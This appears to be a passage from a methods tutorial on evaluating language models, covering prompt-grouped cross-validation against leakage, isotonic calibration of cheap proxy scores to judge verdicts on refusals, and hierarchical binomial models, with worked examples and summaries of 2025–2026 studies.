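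Leakage can also make a new feature look useful when it isn't. In *GRADE*, Zhao (2026) predicted whether runs by AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps) would fail. The baseline used simple counts, such as the number of steps, and Zhao added four features that describe which earlier steps each step relied on. On one collection of coding runs, SWE-agent, these features raised AUROC by 0.085 when Zhao split the runs at random. When all runs of a task were in the same fold, AUROC changed by −0.011, with an interval that included zero.

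This collapse is easy to understand because the 600 SWE-agent runs came from only 35 tasks, and only five of those tasks had any successful run. A model that can recognise the task from the shape of a run can therefore predict most of the outcomes. On tau-bench, which has 660 database runs over 165 tasks, the gain fell from 0.046 to 0.028. The largest gain, 0.142, came from SWE-Gym, which has one run per task, so a random split already keeps tasks apart. Grouping by task could not have lowered this gain, so Zhao counts it as untested by the check.

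Leakage can also lower a result. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026) reports this for a probe that detects when a passage contradicts a language model's memory. The training set contains each example twice, once with a passage that agrees with the model's memory and once with a different name in place of the answer. Splitting by row often puts one version in the training data and the other in the test data. The test row is then nearly identical to a training row but has the opposite label, so a probe that relies on recalling training rows gets it wrong. At layer 8, accuracy on held-out rows was 0.244, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Splitting by example raised it to 0.56.

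The same thing could happen to an evaluator who trains a refusal classifier on pairs of near-identical requests, one harmful and one harmless. A leak between rows with the same label is harder to notice, because it produces a plausible, high score rather than an accuracy far below chance.

Overlap between training and test prompts doesn't always raise the test score much. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, trained a language model to judge whether a translation of a word problem into formal logic matches a reference translation. The training and test problems had different identifiers, but a comparison of the texts showed that 298 of the 950 test rows shared a problem statement with the training data. The AUROC was 0.961 on all rows and 0.955 on the 652 rows without overlap.

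The difference is probably small because a single problem can have both correct and incorrect translations, so remembering the problem helps little in predicting the label. The overlap may still have changed the result on the 298 rows by more than 0.006, because that figure was calculated on all 950 rows, including the 652 clean ones.

### Choosing the group key

The *group key* determines which responses must stay together when the data is split. Two responses should share a key if their verdicts tend to agree for a reason that won't hold on the prompts where the evaluator plans to use the calibrator. The exact prompt is a good key if the 200 invented prompts are unrelated requests. If they are 20 requests in ten wordings each, the key should be the request, since a classifier can recognise a reworded request almost as easily as the original.

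In *READER*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) grouped responses by exact prompt. They gave 500 prompts to 100 models and trained a probe to recognise which model had written a response, keeping all 100 responses to a prompt in one fold. The prompts covered varied tasks and each model answered each prompt once, so the prompts the models shared were the obvious source of leakage.

Jeon and colleagues needed a wider grouping key for their harm classifiers. Their pipeline sent each question to up to 16 models, at different temperatures and through several attack techniques, some of which spread the request over a longer conversation. This produced an average of about 57 rows per question. They grouped the rows by the text of the original question, so that a classifier could not be trained on one model's answer and tested on another model's answer to the same question. Grouping by the full text sent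 to the model would have separated a plain question from its disguised versions. Even the original question may be too narrow a key, because the questions came from 14 data sets, and two data sets can contain the same request in different words.

Grouping prompts by their underlying intent keeps reworded versions of the same prompt in one fold. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) did this in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, where they predicted which prompts would eventually produce an unsafe response, using 5,694 prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench with five initial responses each. Their classifier used embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Without this grouping, it could easily have matched a test prompt to a reworded version in the training data.

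If a data set has no intent labels, an evaluator can link every pair of prompts whose embedding similarity exceeds a cut-off and treat each linked set as one group. A low cut-off can chain unrelated prompts into one enormous group, so it helps to read a sample of the linked pairs near the cut-off.

Sometimes prompts share part of their content. Tong and colleagues grouped items by person for the questions about scientists, by passage for a reading-comprehension benchmark, and by source problem for a set of mathematics problems. A fourth benchmark had only one item per source, so they used ordinary folds there.

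Wider keys give a stricter test but leave fewer groups. Zhao considered grouping the SWE-Gym runs by software repository, which would have kept related tasks together. But only two of the 11 repositories contained any failed runs, so three of every five test folds would have contained only successes. An AUROC requires both outcomes, so Zhao could not compute one. In the invented example, a key that reduced 200 prompts to 20 requests would leave four requests per fold, and the result would depend heavily on which four requests were in the fold.

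Whatever the grouping key, the evaluator should check that it keeps all copies of a prompt on the same side of the split. Comparing identifiers missed Singh and colleagues' overlap because the same problem appeared under two different ones. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes a different fault, in work on probes that rank candidate answers. The identifiers of 195 mathematics items came from row numbers that repeated across parts of a data set, and these items ended up on both sides of a split. The probe picked the best answer 66.9% of the time on that split and 62.7% on a later one without those items, where chance is about 28%. Between the two versions, Kirin also changed how the score handles ties, so the overlap may not account for the whole difference.

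Both faults are easy to find. The evaluator can convert every prompt to lower case, strip punctuation and extra spaces, and search for strings that occur on both sides of the split. The evaluator can then sort the test prompts by their similarity to the nearest training prompt and read the few dozen most similar pairs, which will catch many of the paraphrases.

### Balancing the folds

Folds grouped by prompt differ from one another more than random folds do, because each contains fewer independent units. If the evaluator divides the 200 invented prompts into five folds of 40 at random, A1's refusal rate in a fold has a standard deviation of about 0.04 around the overall 0.20. One fold may well have a rate of 0.12 and another 0.28. When the second fold is held out, the calibrator is fitted to data with a refusal rate below 0.20 and tested on data with a rate of 0.28.

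*Stratified* grouped folds reduce this problem by spreading the verdicts as evenly as the groups allow. Jeon and colleagues balanced their folds on the judges' majority vote, using StratifiedGroupKFold. This routine in the Python library scikit-learn assigns whole groups to folds while trying to keep the share of each label similar. In the running example, the group would be the prompt and the label would be "refused" or "not refused". An evaluator with six models should also check each model's refusal rate in each fold, because folds that are balanced across all 12,000 responses can still be unbalanced for a single model.

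Balancing the folds matters most for rare behaviours. Only 84 of Broadwater and Broadwater's 5,694 prompts drew an unsafe response from the small model Gemma 3n in the first five attempts, an average of about 17 per fold. They used the outcomes of those attempts to assign the intent groups to folds, which makes the folds more alike. They did not give the classifier these outcomes as features of the held-out prompts, so the balancing did not leak test outcomes to it.

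If a few groups contain most of the refusals, no assignment of groups to folds can balance them. The evaluator can then use fewer folds or collect more prompts that draw refusals. Splitting the large groups across folds would bring the leak back.

### Separate prompts for each stage

Training the proxy (here a refusal classifier), fitting the calibrator and testing the result should each use different prompts. If the evaluator uses the same prompts for training and calibration, the classifier will have partly memorised them, so its scores will separate refusals from non-refusals better there than on new prompts. Among responses with a score of 0.95, the judge might find refusals 95% of the time on the training prompts but only 80% of the time on new ones. A calibrator fitted to the 95% figure will make predictions that are too extreme on new prompts.

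With plenty of data, the evaluator can give each stage its own prompts, say 100 for the classifier, 50 for the calibrator and 50 for the test. This leaves little for each. Cross-validation makes better use of the same 200 prompts:

1. Set aside 40 prompts, with their 2,400 responses, for the final test.
2. Divide the other 160 prompts into five folds of 32.
3. For each fold, train the classifier on the other 128 prompts and use it to score the responses to the 32 prompts in the fold.
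4. Fit the calibrator to these scores and the judge's verdicts on all 160 prompts.
5. Train the classifier once more on all 160 prompts, then test it together with the calibrator on the 40 prompts from step 1.

The scores from step 3 are *out-of-fold* scores, because each comes from a classifier that was not trained on the corresponding prompt. The classifier in step 5 is trained on more data than those in step 3, so its scores may have a slightly different scale. The final test will reflect any error this causes.

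If the evaluator skips step 1 and tests the calibrator on the same five folds, the test is not independent. Suppose the evaluator fits the calibrator on folds 1 to 4 and tests it on fold 5. The out-of-fold scores in fold 1 came from a classifier trained on folds 2 to 5, so the verdicts in fold 5 have already influenced the data used to fit the calibrator. Kirin acknowledges this flaw in one analysis, which passed a probe's out-of-fold scores to a second model. The effect is probably smaller than that of sharing prompts outright. To use every prompt for testing without this problem, the evaluator has to repeat steps 2 to 5 inside each of five outer folds, which means training the classifier 30 times instead of six.

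Any choice that depends on the verdicts is part of training. Liu and colleagues trained a probe on activations from a fixed language model, and chose the layer and the strength of the penalty on large weights using prompts that were in neither the fitting nor the test data. Yen concludes that accuracy under a leaky split should not be used to choose a layer. Steps that don't use the verdicts, such as rescaling the features, can also carry information across the split, and Tong and colleagues recomputed these steps within each training fold.

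The log-probability of a refusal opening needs no training, so two sets of prompts are enough, one to fit the calibrator and one for the test. But if the evaluator chose "I can't" over "I'm sorry" because it predicted the verdicts better, that choice was a form of training, and the test set should exclude the prompts used to make it.

### When a row split is right

Some evaluators will use the calibrator only on the same fixed prompts. For example, a company might run its 200 prompts on A1 every week and want to replace most of the judge's verdicts with proxy scores. A prompt's past refusal rate is then useful and available each time, so a row split matches the intended use. In the worked case, 0.09 is the correct error figure for new responses to old prompts.

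It is also the error the proxy has to beat. A calibrator with an error of 0.10 on these prompts is worse than a table of past refusal rates, which takes no effort to consult. The table stops being reliable when the company updates the model. An evaluator who wants the calibrator to track such changes should hold out all responses from one version of the model, on the same prompts, and test whether the calibrator predicts their refusal rates.

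### What a prompt-grouped split leaves untested

In a grouped split, the test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts. If the 200 harmless requests are mostly about cooking and travel, a good result on held-out requests does not show how well the proxy works on questions about medicine. Tong and colleagues trained their detector on questions about scientists and applied it unchanged to other subjects. For a Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.861 on held-out scientists, 0.911 on buildings, 0.837 on athletes and 0.724 on musicians. The question sets also differed in size and in the share of correct answers, so the subject may not explain all the variation. Liu and colleagues likewise report limits in a probe when they moved from their varied agent prompts to mathematics, although it had done well on unseen prompts of the original kind.

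An evaluator can test for this in advance by using the topic as the group key and holding out one topic at a time. However, the 200 prompts might cover only eight topics, and eight results give at best a rough idea of how the calibrator will do on a ninth.

A proxy can also do well on unseen prompts by detecting the type of question. If a classifier has learned only that models often refuse harmless requests that mention knives or poison, it will predict the same refusal rate for every model, so it can't help decide which model refuses more.

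Kirin ran into this problem with a probe that reads a model's activations early in its reasoning and predicts whether the final answer will be correct. On held-out logic questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's stated confidence. But on a second set of questions, a baseline that combined stated confidence with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which held difficulty constant. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score 74% of the time, so its scores reflected more than difficulty. An evaluator can do the same for refusals by checking whether, on a given prompt, the proxy gives higher scores to the models that refuse more often.

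The largest gap in a prompt-grouped split is that it does not test the calibrator on new models. All six models in the invented example appear on both sides of the split, so the calibrator is fitted to data on how each one's scores relate to its refusals. The fit includes no such data for D1, the model from a fourth family.

After choosing their classifier, Jeon and colleagues tested it on 42,899 responses to questions from two benchmarks not used in training. Four models wrote these responses; two were new to the classifier and two had also supplied training data. The benchmarks label each question as harmful or safe regardless of the answer, so a classifier can score well by recognising harmful questions. Because the questions, some of the models and the source of the labels all changed at once, a poor result would not show which change caused it. Holding out a whole model family while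 keeping the same prompts and judge changes only the models.

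## Fitting an isotonic calibration map

After setting aside the test prompts, the evaluator uses the scores and verdicts from the remaining prompts to fit a function that turns a score into a refusal rate. An isotonic map assumes only that the refusal rate never falls as the score rises. The evaluator picks the function closest to the observed rates among all those that meet this condition.

### The least-squares problem

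The evaluator sorts the responses by score and groups those with the same score into levels. Level $j$ has $n_j$ verdicts, of which $k_j$ are refusals, so its raw rate is $r_j = k_j/n_j$. The isotonic fit is the set of rates $f_1 \le f_2 \le \dots \le f_J$ that minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} n_j\,(r_j - f_j)^2$$

Fitting to individual zero-or-one verdicts gives the same map as fitting to the rates $r_j$ weighted by the verdict counts $n_j$. The squared error of the verdicts at level $j$ is $n_j(r_j - f_j)^2 + n_j r_j(1-r_j)$, and the second term doesn't depend on $f_j$. The map therefore has the lowest Brier score on the fitting data of any non-decreasing function of the score.

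### Pooling adjacent violators

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds this minimum exactly. It starts at the lowest score and works upwards, merging neighbouring levels wherever the rate falls. The table shows the result for five invented score levels. Each level contains one model's ten responses to one prompt, except −5, which contains the responses to three prompts.

| Score | Verdicts | Refusals | Raw rate | Fitted rate |
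|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −7 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 30 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| −3 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| −1 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The rate rises from 0.10 to 0.40 between the first two levels, so the algorithm leaves both unchanged at first. At −5 the rate falls to 0.20, which violates the condition, so the algorithm pools the levels at −7 and −5 into one block with 10 refusals in 40 verdicts, a rate of 0.25. It then checks this block against the first level, and 0.25 is still above 0.10. The rate rises to 0.70 at −3 but falls to 0.60 at −1, which is a second violation. Pooling those two levels gives 13 refusals in 20 verdicts, a rate of 0.65.

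The algorithm has to look back after each merger because one merger can cause another. If there were three refusals at −9 instead of one, the first rate would be 0.30, which is higher than the pooled rate of 0.25 that follows it. The algorithm would then merge all three levels into one block with 13 refusals in 50 verdicts, a rate of 0.26.

The weights determine where the pooled rate falls. Lowering the level at −7 to 0.20 would give a weighted squared error of $10 \times 0.2^2 = 0.40$, and raising the level at −5 to 0.40 would give 1.20. Setting both to 0.25 gives 0.30, the lowest possible.

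The algorithm determines rates only at scores in the fitting data. For scores in between, *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization* (Liu, Brahma and Henao, 2026) describes drawing a straight line between neighbouring blocks. A score of −4 is halfway between −5, where the fitted rate is 0.25, and −3, where it is 0.65, so its predicted rate is 0.45.

### What the fit preserves

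Multiplying each fitted rate by its number of verdicts and adding the results gives $1 + 2.5 + 7.5 + 6.5 + 6.5 = 24$ refusals, the number the judge found. The totals always match because each block's rate is the average of its own verdicts. An unweighted average of 0.40 and 0.20 would have put the second block at 0.30 and the total at 26.

Agreement between the average prediction and the average verdict on the fitting data is therefore no evidence that the map works. The two averages can also differ for individual models. If A1 and A2 have the same scores but A1 refuses 30% of the time and A2 10%, the map predicts 20% for both.

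Because the map preserves the sample mean, it also depends on how the evaluator chose the sample. Selecting responses by score is harmless, because the refusal rate at each score stays the same, but selecting them by verdict changes those rates. If the evaluator keeps equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals from a set with a refusal rate of 0.20, the odds of refusal at every score quadruple, so a true rate of 0.10 appears as 0.31. Weighting each verdict by the inverse of its probability of selection corrects this.

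Landesberg and Narayan measured the bias on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, predicting which answer users had preferred. The first answer won about 51% of the time in the test data. When they fitted the calibrator to a sample in which it won 30% of the time, the estimated rate was 0.14 too low, and with 70% it was 0.14 too high. The Rogan-Gladen correction, which uses only a yes-or-no version of the score, was off by less than 0.007 on average. But when the fitting and test samples had the same mix, the calibrated score had an error of 0.009, against 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen, because a cut-off discards information about how high each score is. The full score is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who can draw the labelled sample at random.

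An isotonic map never reverses the order of two scores, but it can make them equal, which can change the AUROC. In the five-level example, the AUROC rises from 0.69 to 0.72 because pooling removes comparisons in which the higher score had the lower refusal rate. The rise is measured on the same verdicts used to choose which levels to pool, so it doesn't show that the map will rank new responses better. If −1 does indicate more refusals than −3, tying them makes the ranking slightly worse.

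The map can fit a sudden jump or a gradual rise equally well, and the evaluator doesn't have to choose a formula or a number of bins. However, it also fits chance variation wherever that variation is upward.

### Extreme predictions from few prompts

This causes the most trouble at the ends of the range. The fitted rate at the highest score is the largest of the average rates over the top level, the top two levels, the top three, and so on. In the example these averages are 0.60, 0.65, 0.38, 0.38 and 0.34, so the fitted rate is 0.65. Because the averages are noisy, the largest tends to be too high. The fitted rate at the lowest score tends to be too low, because it is the smallest of the corresponding averages from the bottom up.

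If the top step of the map contains only one prompt, its prediction can easily be 1.0. A prompt with a true refusal rate of 0.80 produces ten refusals out of ten about 11% of the time. At the other end, a run of harmless prompts with no observed refusals gets a prediction of exactly 0, even though refusals may only be rare. The Brier penalty for such a mistake is at most 1, but the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, becomes infinite after a single refusal.

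A *minimum step size* prevents a single prompt from determining a step's rate. Suppose the evaluator requires ten prompts per step, and the top step has one prompt with ten refusals in ten responses. The next step has nine prompts with 54 refusals in 90 responses. Merging them gives 64 refusals in 100 responses, a rate of 0.64, and preserves the total number of refusals and the order of the steps. The merged rate still has a standard error of about 0.08 if the refusal rates of prompts within the step have a standard deviation of 0.2. The evaluator can compare several minimum sizes by cross-validation on the training prompts, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same fold.

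The size of a step has to be counted in prompts, because all six models' responses to one prompt may fall on the same step, giving it sixty verdicts from that prompt alone.

Prompts with more repeats can also have too much influence on the fit. If one prompt has 100 responses and its neighbours have ten each, weighting every verdict equally gives that prompt ten times the influence of each neighbour. The evaluator can instead pool each prompt's repeats into one rate and weight it by the equivalent number of independent verdicts. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5 among prompts with similar scores, ten responses count as 1.8 independent verdicts and 100 count as 2.0, so the weights should be almost equal. The weighted mean of the fitted values then equals the weighted mean of the prompt rates, which may differ from the share of refusals among all verdicts.

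Even with a minimum step size, the map can still predict exactly 0 or 1, because ten harmless prompts often draw no refusals. *Clipping* raises predictions below a floor, say 0.01, to that floor and lowers predictions above 0.99 to 0.99. This keeps the logarithmic score finite but shifts the mean. If the map predicts 0 for 30% of responses, the floor adds 0.003 to the estimated overall rate, which hardly matters when the refusal rate is 0.20. But if a model refuses 0.05% of benign requests, a floor of 0.01 is 20 times the true rate, so the evaluator needs a much lower floor or direct verdicts.

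### Scores outside the range and flat stretches

An isotonic map has no data above the highest fitted score, and the usual practice is to extend the last rate. In the five-level example, every score above −1 gets 0.65. Suppose 10% of the responses from D1, the invented model from a fourth family, score above −1. If the refusal rate keeps rising or stays level, the true rate for those responses lies between 0.65 and 1, so D1's overall rate could be up to 0.035 higher than predicted, even if the map is right everywhere else.

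Landesberg and Narayan treat it as a warning sign when more than 5% of scores fall outside the labelled range. If the map is also nearly flat at the edge, they report only a ranking and bounds, not an estimated level, until someone has judged responses in the missing part of the range. Because scores are easy to obtain, the evaluator can avoid much of this problem by looking at them first and including responses from both ends of the range among those sent to the judge.

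Flat stretches inside the range hide differences. The map predicts 0.25 at both −7 and −5, so two models with these scores look equally likely to refuse. A flat stretch means only that the verdicts gave no clear evidence of a rise, so the true rate may well climb across it.

*Smoothing* restores some of the slope, for example by placing each block's rate at its average score and joining these points with straight lines. The middle block's average score is −5.5 and the top block's is −2, so the predictions become 0.19 at −7 and 0.31 at −5. Interpolation does not preserve the mean exactly, so the predicted total falls from 24 refusals to 23.9. The smoothed slope is a guess about how the rate changes within the block, so the evaluator should keep it only if it improves predictions on held-out prompts.

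### A relation that is not monotone

Suppose one model begins some refusals with "I'm sorry" and the proxy covers only "I can't", so those refusals get low scores. With 100 verdicts at each of three score levels, the raw refusal rates might be 0.30, 0.10 and 0.60, from the lowest score to the highest. The isotonic fit pools the first two levels at 0.20, which is too low for the first and too high for the second. If the refusal rate fell at every step as the score rose, the algorithm would merge all the levels and predict the overall mean for every response.

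Plotting the raw rates in about ten score bins, each with the same number of prompts, will usually reveal any large dip. A fall between two bins with only a few prompts each may be due to chance, but if the rate falls across several well-filled bins, the evaluator needs a better proxy or a second covariate. Here, that covariate could be the log-probability of "I'm sorry".

Landesberg and Narayan build a second covariate into the fit, using response length because language-model judges often give longer answers higher scores. Their cheap judge's score plays the role of the proxy, and the expensive judge supplies the target. The procedure has four steps:

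1. Fit a smooth function of the cheap score and the length to the expensive judge's labels. The function uses splines (smoothly joined curve segments) and a penalty on large coefficients. Its output is an index.
2. Replace each index value by its rank among the labelled responses, scaled from 0 to 1.
3. Fit an isotonic map from rank to label.
4. Repeat the first three steps with each fold left out, to get out-of-fold predictions for the labelled responses. Then fit once more on all the labels to get the map for new responses.

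They suggest assigning folds by hashing the prompt's identifier, which converts each identifier to a fixed fold number and so keeps all responses to a prompt in the same fold. Replacing the index with its ranks does not move the isotonic steps, because the algorithm uses only the order of the index.

The last stage again preserves the mean, but the predicted rate now rises with the index rather than with the original score. For responses of a given length, a higher score can give a lower prediction where the smooth function decreases. Including length also means that a refusal-opening proxy takes more compute, because the evaluator has to generate each full response to measure its length.

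Landesberg and Narayan compared the versions on five configurations of Llama models, with GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 as the expensive one. They averaged the results over runs with 500 to about 5,000 prompts, of which 5% to 100% were labelled.

| Method | Error in the estimated mean score (0 to 1 scale) | Pairs of configurations in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.083 | 90.9% |
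| Isotonic map | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Isotonic map with length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

The isotonic map removed nearly three quarters of the error but barely improved the ranking, as expected, because it preserves the order of the scores. Adding length improved the ranking but slightly worsened the estimated level. Based on this table, an evaluator who wants a rate has no reason to add length by default. The error column excludes a deliberately unhelpful configuration that the ranking column includes, so the two columns aren't quite comparable. Because GPT-5 supplied the labels, a smaller error means closer agreement with GPT-5, and the experiment did not measure GPT-5's own mistakes.

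A map fitted to few labels is also uncertain as a whole. With 1,000 prompts and labels for 5% of them, this uncertainty made up about 90% of the variance of the estimated mean. Nominal 95% intervals that treated the fitted map as exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time, depending on the sample size. Landesberg and Narayan resampled whole prompts with replacement 2,000 times, refitted the map each time, and corrected for its average error on the labelled responses. This raised coverage to between 93% and 99%. They note that the jumps in an isotonic fit make a formal guarantee difficult for a simpler method based on leaving out folds, so they rely on these experiments to check coverage.

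### Mapping a model jury to hospital specialists

In a study at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used isotonic maps to replace specialists' scores. They had ten language models diagnose real inpatient cases. Three of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, also formed the jury that scored the diagnoses. They found no sign that a juror favoured its own diagnoses.

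The jurors rated each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on accuracy, alternative diagnoses, reasoning and patient safety. For calibration, panels of two specialists scored 330 diagnoses, 300 by a language model (one per case) and 30 by the hospital's ward doctors. The jury was about one point stricter than the panels. Bassett and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic map for each juror on each of the four criteria, 12 in all. Because jurors gave whole numbers, each map had at most five score levels, with an average of 66 panel scores per level.

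The maps were tested by five-fold cross-validation and then refitted on all 330 scores. The paper doesn't state whether the folds kept each case together, and leaves the details to a companion paper. Any leakage between folds would be small, because the 300 model diagnoses came from 300 different cases and only the 30 ward diagnoses could share a case with another diagnosis. A larger problem is that the 300 model diagnoses came from 23 models, and about 13 per model is too few to check whether one map suits every model.

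By construction, the calibrated scores matched the panels' scores on average, but calibration also shrank the differences between the systems under test. On a combined score, GPT-5.1 went from 3.35 to 4.01 and the ward doctors from 2.50 to 3.57, so the gap fell from 0.85 to 0.44. Bassett and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the scale's upper limit, because the maps raise all scores but none can exceed 5.

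Random error in the jury's scores is probably another cause. If a juror's score for a single case is noisy, a one-point increase in it corresponds to an average increase of less than one point in the panel's score, so the map rises slowly. Averaging over 300 cases removes most of the noise from a system's mean score, but the map has already pulled each case's score towards the middle, which shrinks the real differences between systems. Fitting one map to several models can shrink the differences between their refusal rates in the same way.

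The maps also predict average scores, so they are a poor guide to how often a score is very low. Between 10% and 18% of each model's raw scores fell below 2. After calibration, at most 2% fell below 2.5, a cut-off that Bassett and colleagues chose as a stricter equivalent. To estimate how often diagnoses are dangerous, an evaluator should turn the panel's scores into yes-or-no verdicts at the chosen cut-off and calibrate to those.

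### Separate maps for groups

The same score may mean different things for medical and cooking questions, so Liu and colleagues fitted a separate isotonic map to each group of similar texts. They worked mainly on summaries, using a model that needs little compute to predict the scores that compute-heavy automatic metrics would give. They embedded each document and summary, clustered the embeddings, and fitted one map per cluster for each kind of score.

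Averaged over nine performance measures, this method came first or tied for first on 4.8 of six quality dimensions, compared with 2.2 for binning within clusters and 0.6 for the uncalibrated scores. These comparisons don't include a single isotonic map for all clusters, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the grouping.

On a set with human ratings of faithfulness, the group-wise maps reduced the average gap between predicted and observed scores from 0.017 to 0.007. But the Brier score rose from 0.052 to 0.060, although the paper's text describes the change as an improvement. If the table is right, the predictions became better calibrated but less informative about individual summaries.

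Grouping uses up data quickly. Liu and colleagues used 30% of their summarization data for clustering, 30% for training the score, 30% for calibration and 10% for the test. The same split of the 200 invented prompts would leave 60 for calibration, or 12 in each of five topics. With a minimum step of ten prompts, each topic's map would be a single constant. Even without a minimum, each map would be less accurate than one fitted to all 60 prompts. Where the true rate rises steadily, the error of an isotonic fit is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of prompts, so using a fifth of the prompts makes the error about 1.7 times as large.

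Grouping by model wastes less data when every model answers every prompt, because each map can still use all the calibration prompts. It also makes each model's average prediction match its judged rate on the fitting data. But a new model such as D1 has no map until the judge has scored some of its responses. A compromise is to include the group as a covariate in the smooth index, which lets groups differ in level while sharing one isotonic map.

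## Fitting a hierarchical binomial model

An isotonic map predicts the same refusal rate for every response with the same score, whichever prompt or language model it came from. A *hierarchical binomial model* adds an effect for each prompt and each language model. The evaluator can then use the verdicts on a prompt to refine the estimate for that prompt, and can calculate how far a new prompt's rate may lie from the prediction, but has to assume a shape for the relation between score and refusal.

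### The formula

Let $k_{ij}$ be the number of refusals among the $n_{ij}$ responses that model $j$ gives to prompt $i$, and let $x_{ij}$ be the proxy score minus its average over the fitting data. The model is

$$k_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{ij},\ \theta_{ij})$$

$$\log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}} = \alpha + \beta x_{ij} + u_i + v_j$$

$$u_i \sim \text{Normal}(0,\ \sigma_u^2), \qquad v_j \sim \text{Normal}(0,\ \sigma_v^2)$$

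The binomial distribution describes the chance element in repeated answers. Each response is a refusal with probability $\theta_{ij}$, independently of the others. The model works with the log-odds of this rate because log-odds can take any value, whereas a rate has to stay between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- $\alpha$, the intercept: the log-odds of refusal for a typical prompt and a typical model at the average score.
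- $\beta$, the slope: the change in the log-odds when the score rises by one.
- $u_i$, the prompt effect: how much more or less often models refuse prompt $i$ than its scores suggest.
- $v_j$, the model effect: how much more or less often model $j$ refuses than its scores suggest.
- $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$: the standard deviations of the prompt effects and the model effects.

The model is hierarchical because it also estimates the two standard deviations from the data, and these limit how large the individual effects are likely to be.

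In the invented example, A1's score on prompt 1 is −1.2. Suppose the average score is −7.2, so $x$ is 6. Suppose also that the fit gives an intercept of −2, a slope of 0.3, an effect of 0.3 for prompt 1 and an effect of 0.4 for A1. The log-odds are then $-2 + 0.3 \times 6 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.5$, which corresponds to a refusal rate of 0.62, close to the judged rate of 0.6.

Most published hierarchical models of evaluation data describe outcomes without using a proxy score. Without the term $\beta x_{ij}$, the formula is essentially a *Rasch model*, which the statistician Georg Rasch developed for school tests. It predicts a pupil's answer from the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Adding the proxy score extends this model, and the studies described below don't test how much the score helps.

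The single slope $\beta$ does not separate whether prompts with higher scores draw more refusals from whether models with higher scores on the same prompt refuse more. An evaluator who wants to compare models can replace $x_{ij}$ with two terms, the prompt's average score across models and each model's deviation from it, and give each term its own slope.

### When the slope should vary by model

A model effect shifts a model's log-odds by the same amount at every score, so it can't account for a score that is more informative for some models than for others. For example, one model may open nearly all its refusals with "I can't", while another often opens with a sentence of sympathy. To allow for such differences, the evaluator can replace $\beta$ with $\beta + b_j$, where the deviations $b_j$ follow their own normal distribution.

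Suppose two models have log-odds of refusal of −1.5 at the average score, but slopes of 0.6 and 0.2. Their refusal rates are 0.57 and 0.29 three points above the average score, and 0.04 and 0.11 three points below it. The model that refuses more at high scores refuses less at low ones, and no pair of model effects could reproduce this with a common slope.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) fitted slopes of this kind in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, but with reasoning effort as the predictor instead of a proxy score. They ran four language models on the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for assistants that search the web and use tools, with ten repeats per task, and collected 11,650 results. They let the slope differ by model and by task difficulty. A common slope would have hidden that more reasoning effort raised o3-mini's success rate at all three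 levels of difficulty but had no clear effect on o1's success rate on hard tasks.

Luettgau and colleagues ran the other two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, only without reasoning. The models' estimated slopes were close to zero, but the data contained no information about these slopes, so the estimates reflect the prior assumptions. Similarly, if one model gives all 200 harmless prompts very low scores, the evaluator can estimate its refusal rate at low scores but can learn little about its slope.

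The invented data have ten responses to each of 200 prompts, which is usually enough to estimate each language model's slope well, so an evaluator loses little by letting the slope vary between models. With only 20 judged prompts per language model, the individual slopes would be noisy, and the hierarchical model would pull them strongly towards the common slope.

### Partial pooling

This pull towards a common value is *partial pooling*, and it applies to prompts and models as well as slopes. It is easiest to calculate with a beta distribution in place of normal effects. Suppose refusal rates vary across prompts according to a beta distribution with mean 0.20 and weight 5, which means that it counts as much as five earlier responses with one refusal among them. After $k$ refusals in $n$ responses, the estimated rate for a prompt is

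$$\frac{0.20 \times 5 + k}{5 + n}$$

| Refusals | Responses | Raw rate | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Five refusals in five responses raise the estimate only to 0.60, because few prompts have rates near 1 and a prompt with a moderate rate can produce five refusals by chance. After 50 responses, the data outweigh the prior (the distribution assumed before seeing the prompt's verdicts).

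The weight is smaller when prompts differ more. A weight of 5 corresponds to an intraclass correlation of $1/(5+1) \approx 0.17$. At the running example's value of 0.5, the weight is 1, so the estimated refusal rate is 0.87 for a prompt with five refusals in five samples and 0.03 for a prompt with none in five. A hierarchical model estimates the mean and the weight from all the prompts together, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose them.

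A proxy score changes the value towards which the model pulls each prompt's estimate. Take two prompts with no refusals in five responses. If the score predicts a rate of 0.05 for one and 0.60 for the other, and each prediction has the same weight as five responses, the estimates are 0.025 and 0.30.

Kher and colleagues use the same beta formula but fix the prior by hand and treat every prompt separately. To measure refusals, they gave GPT-4o mini, a small older model, 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. They chose a prior with mean 0.5 and weight 1 because they expected most rates to be near 0 or 1. Each prompt then has a *posterior*, a distribution of plausible rates given the verdicts. They can use these posteriors to calculate more than an average. For example, they found a 0.9 probability that at least one of the requests had a refusal rate below 2%.

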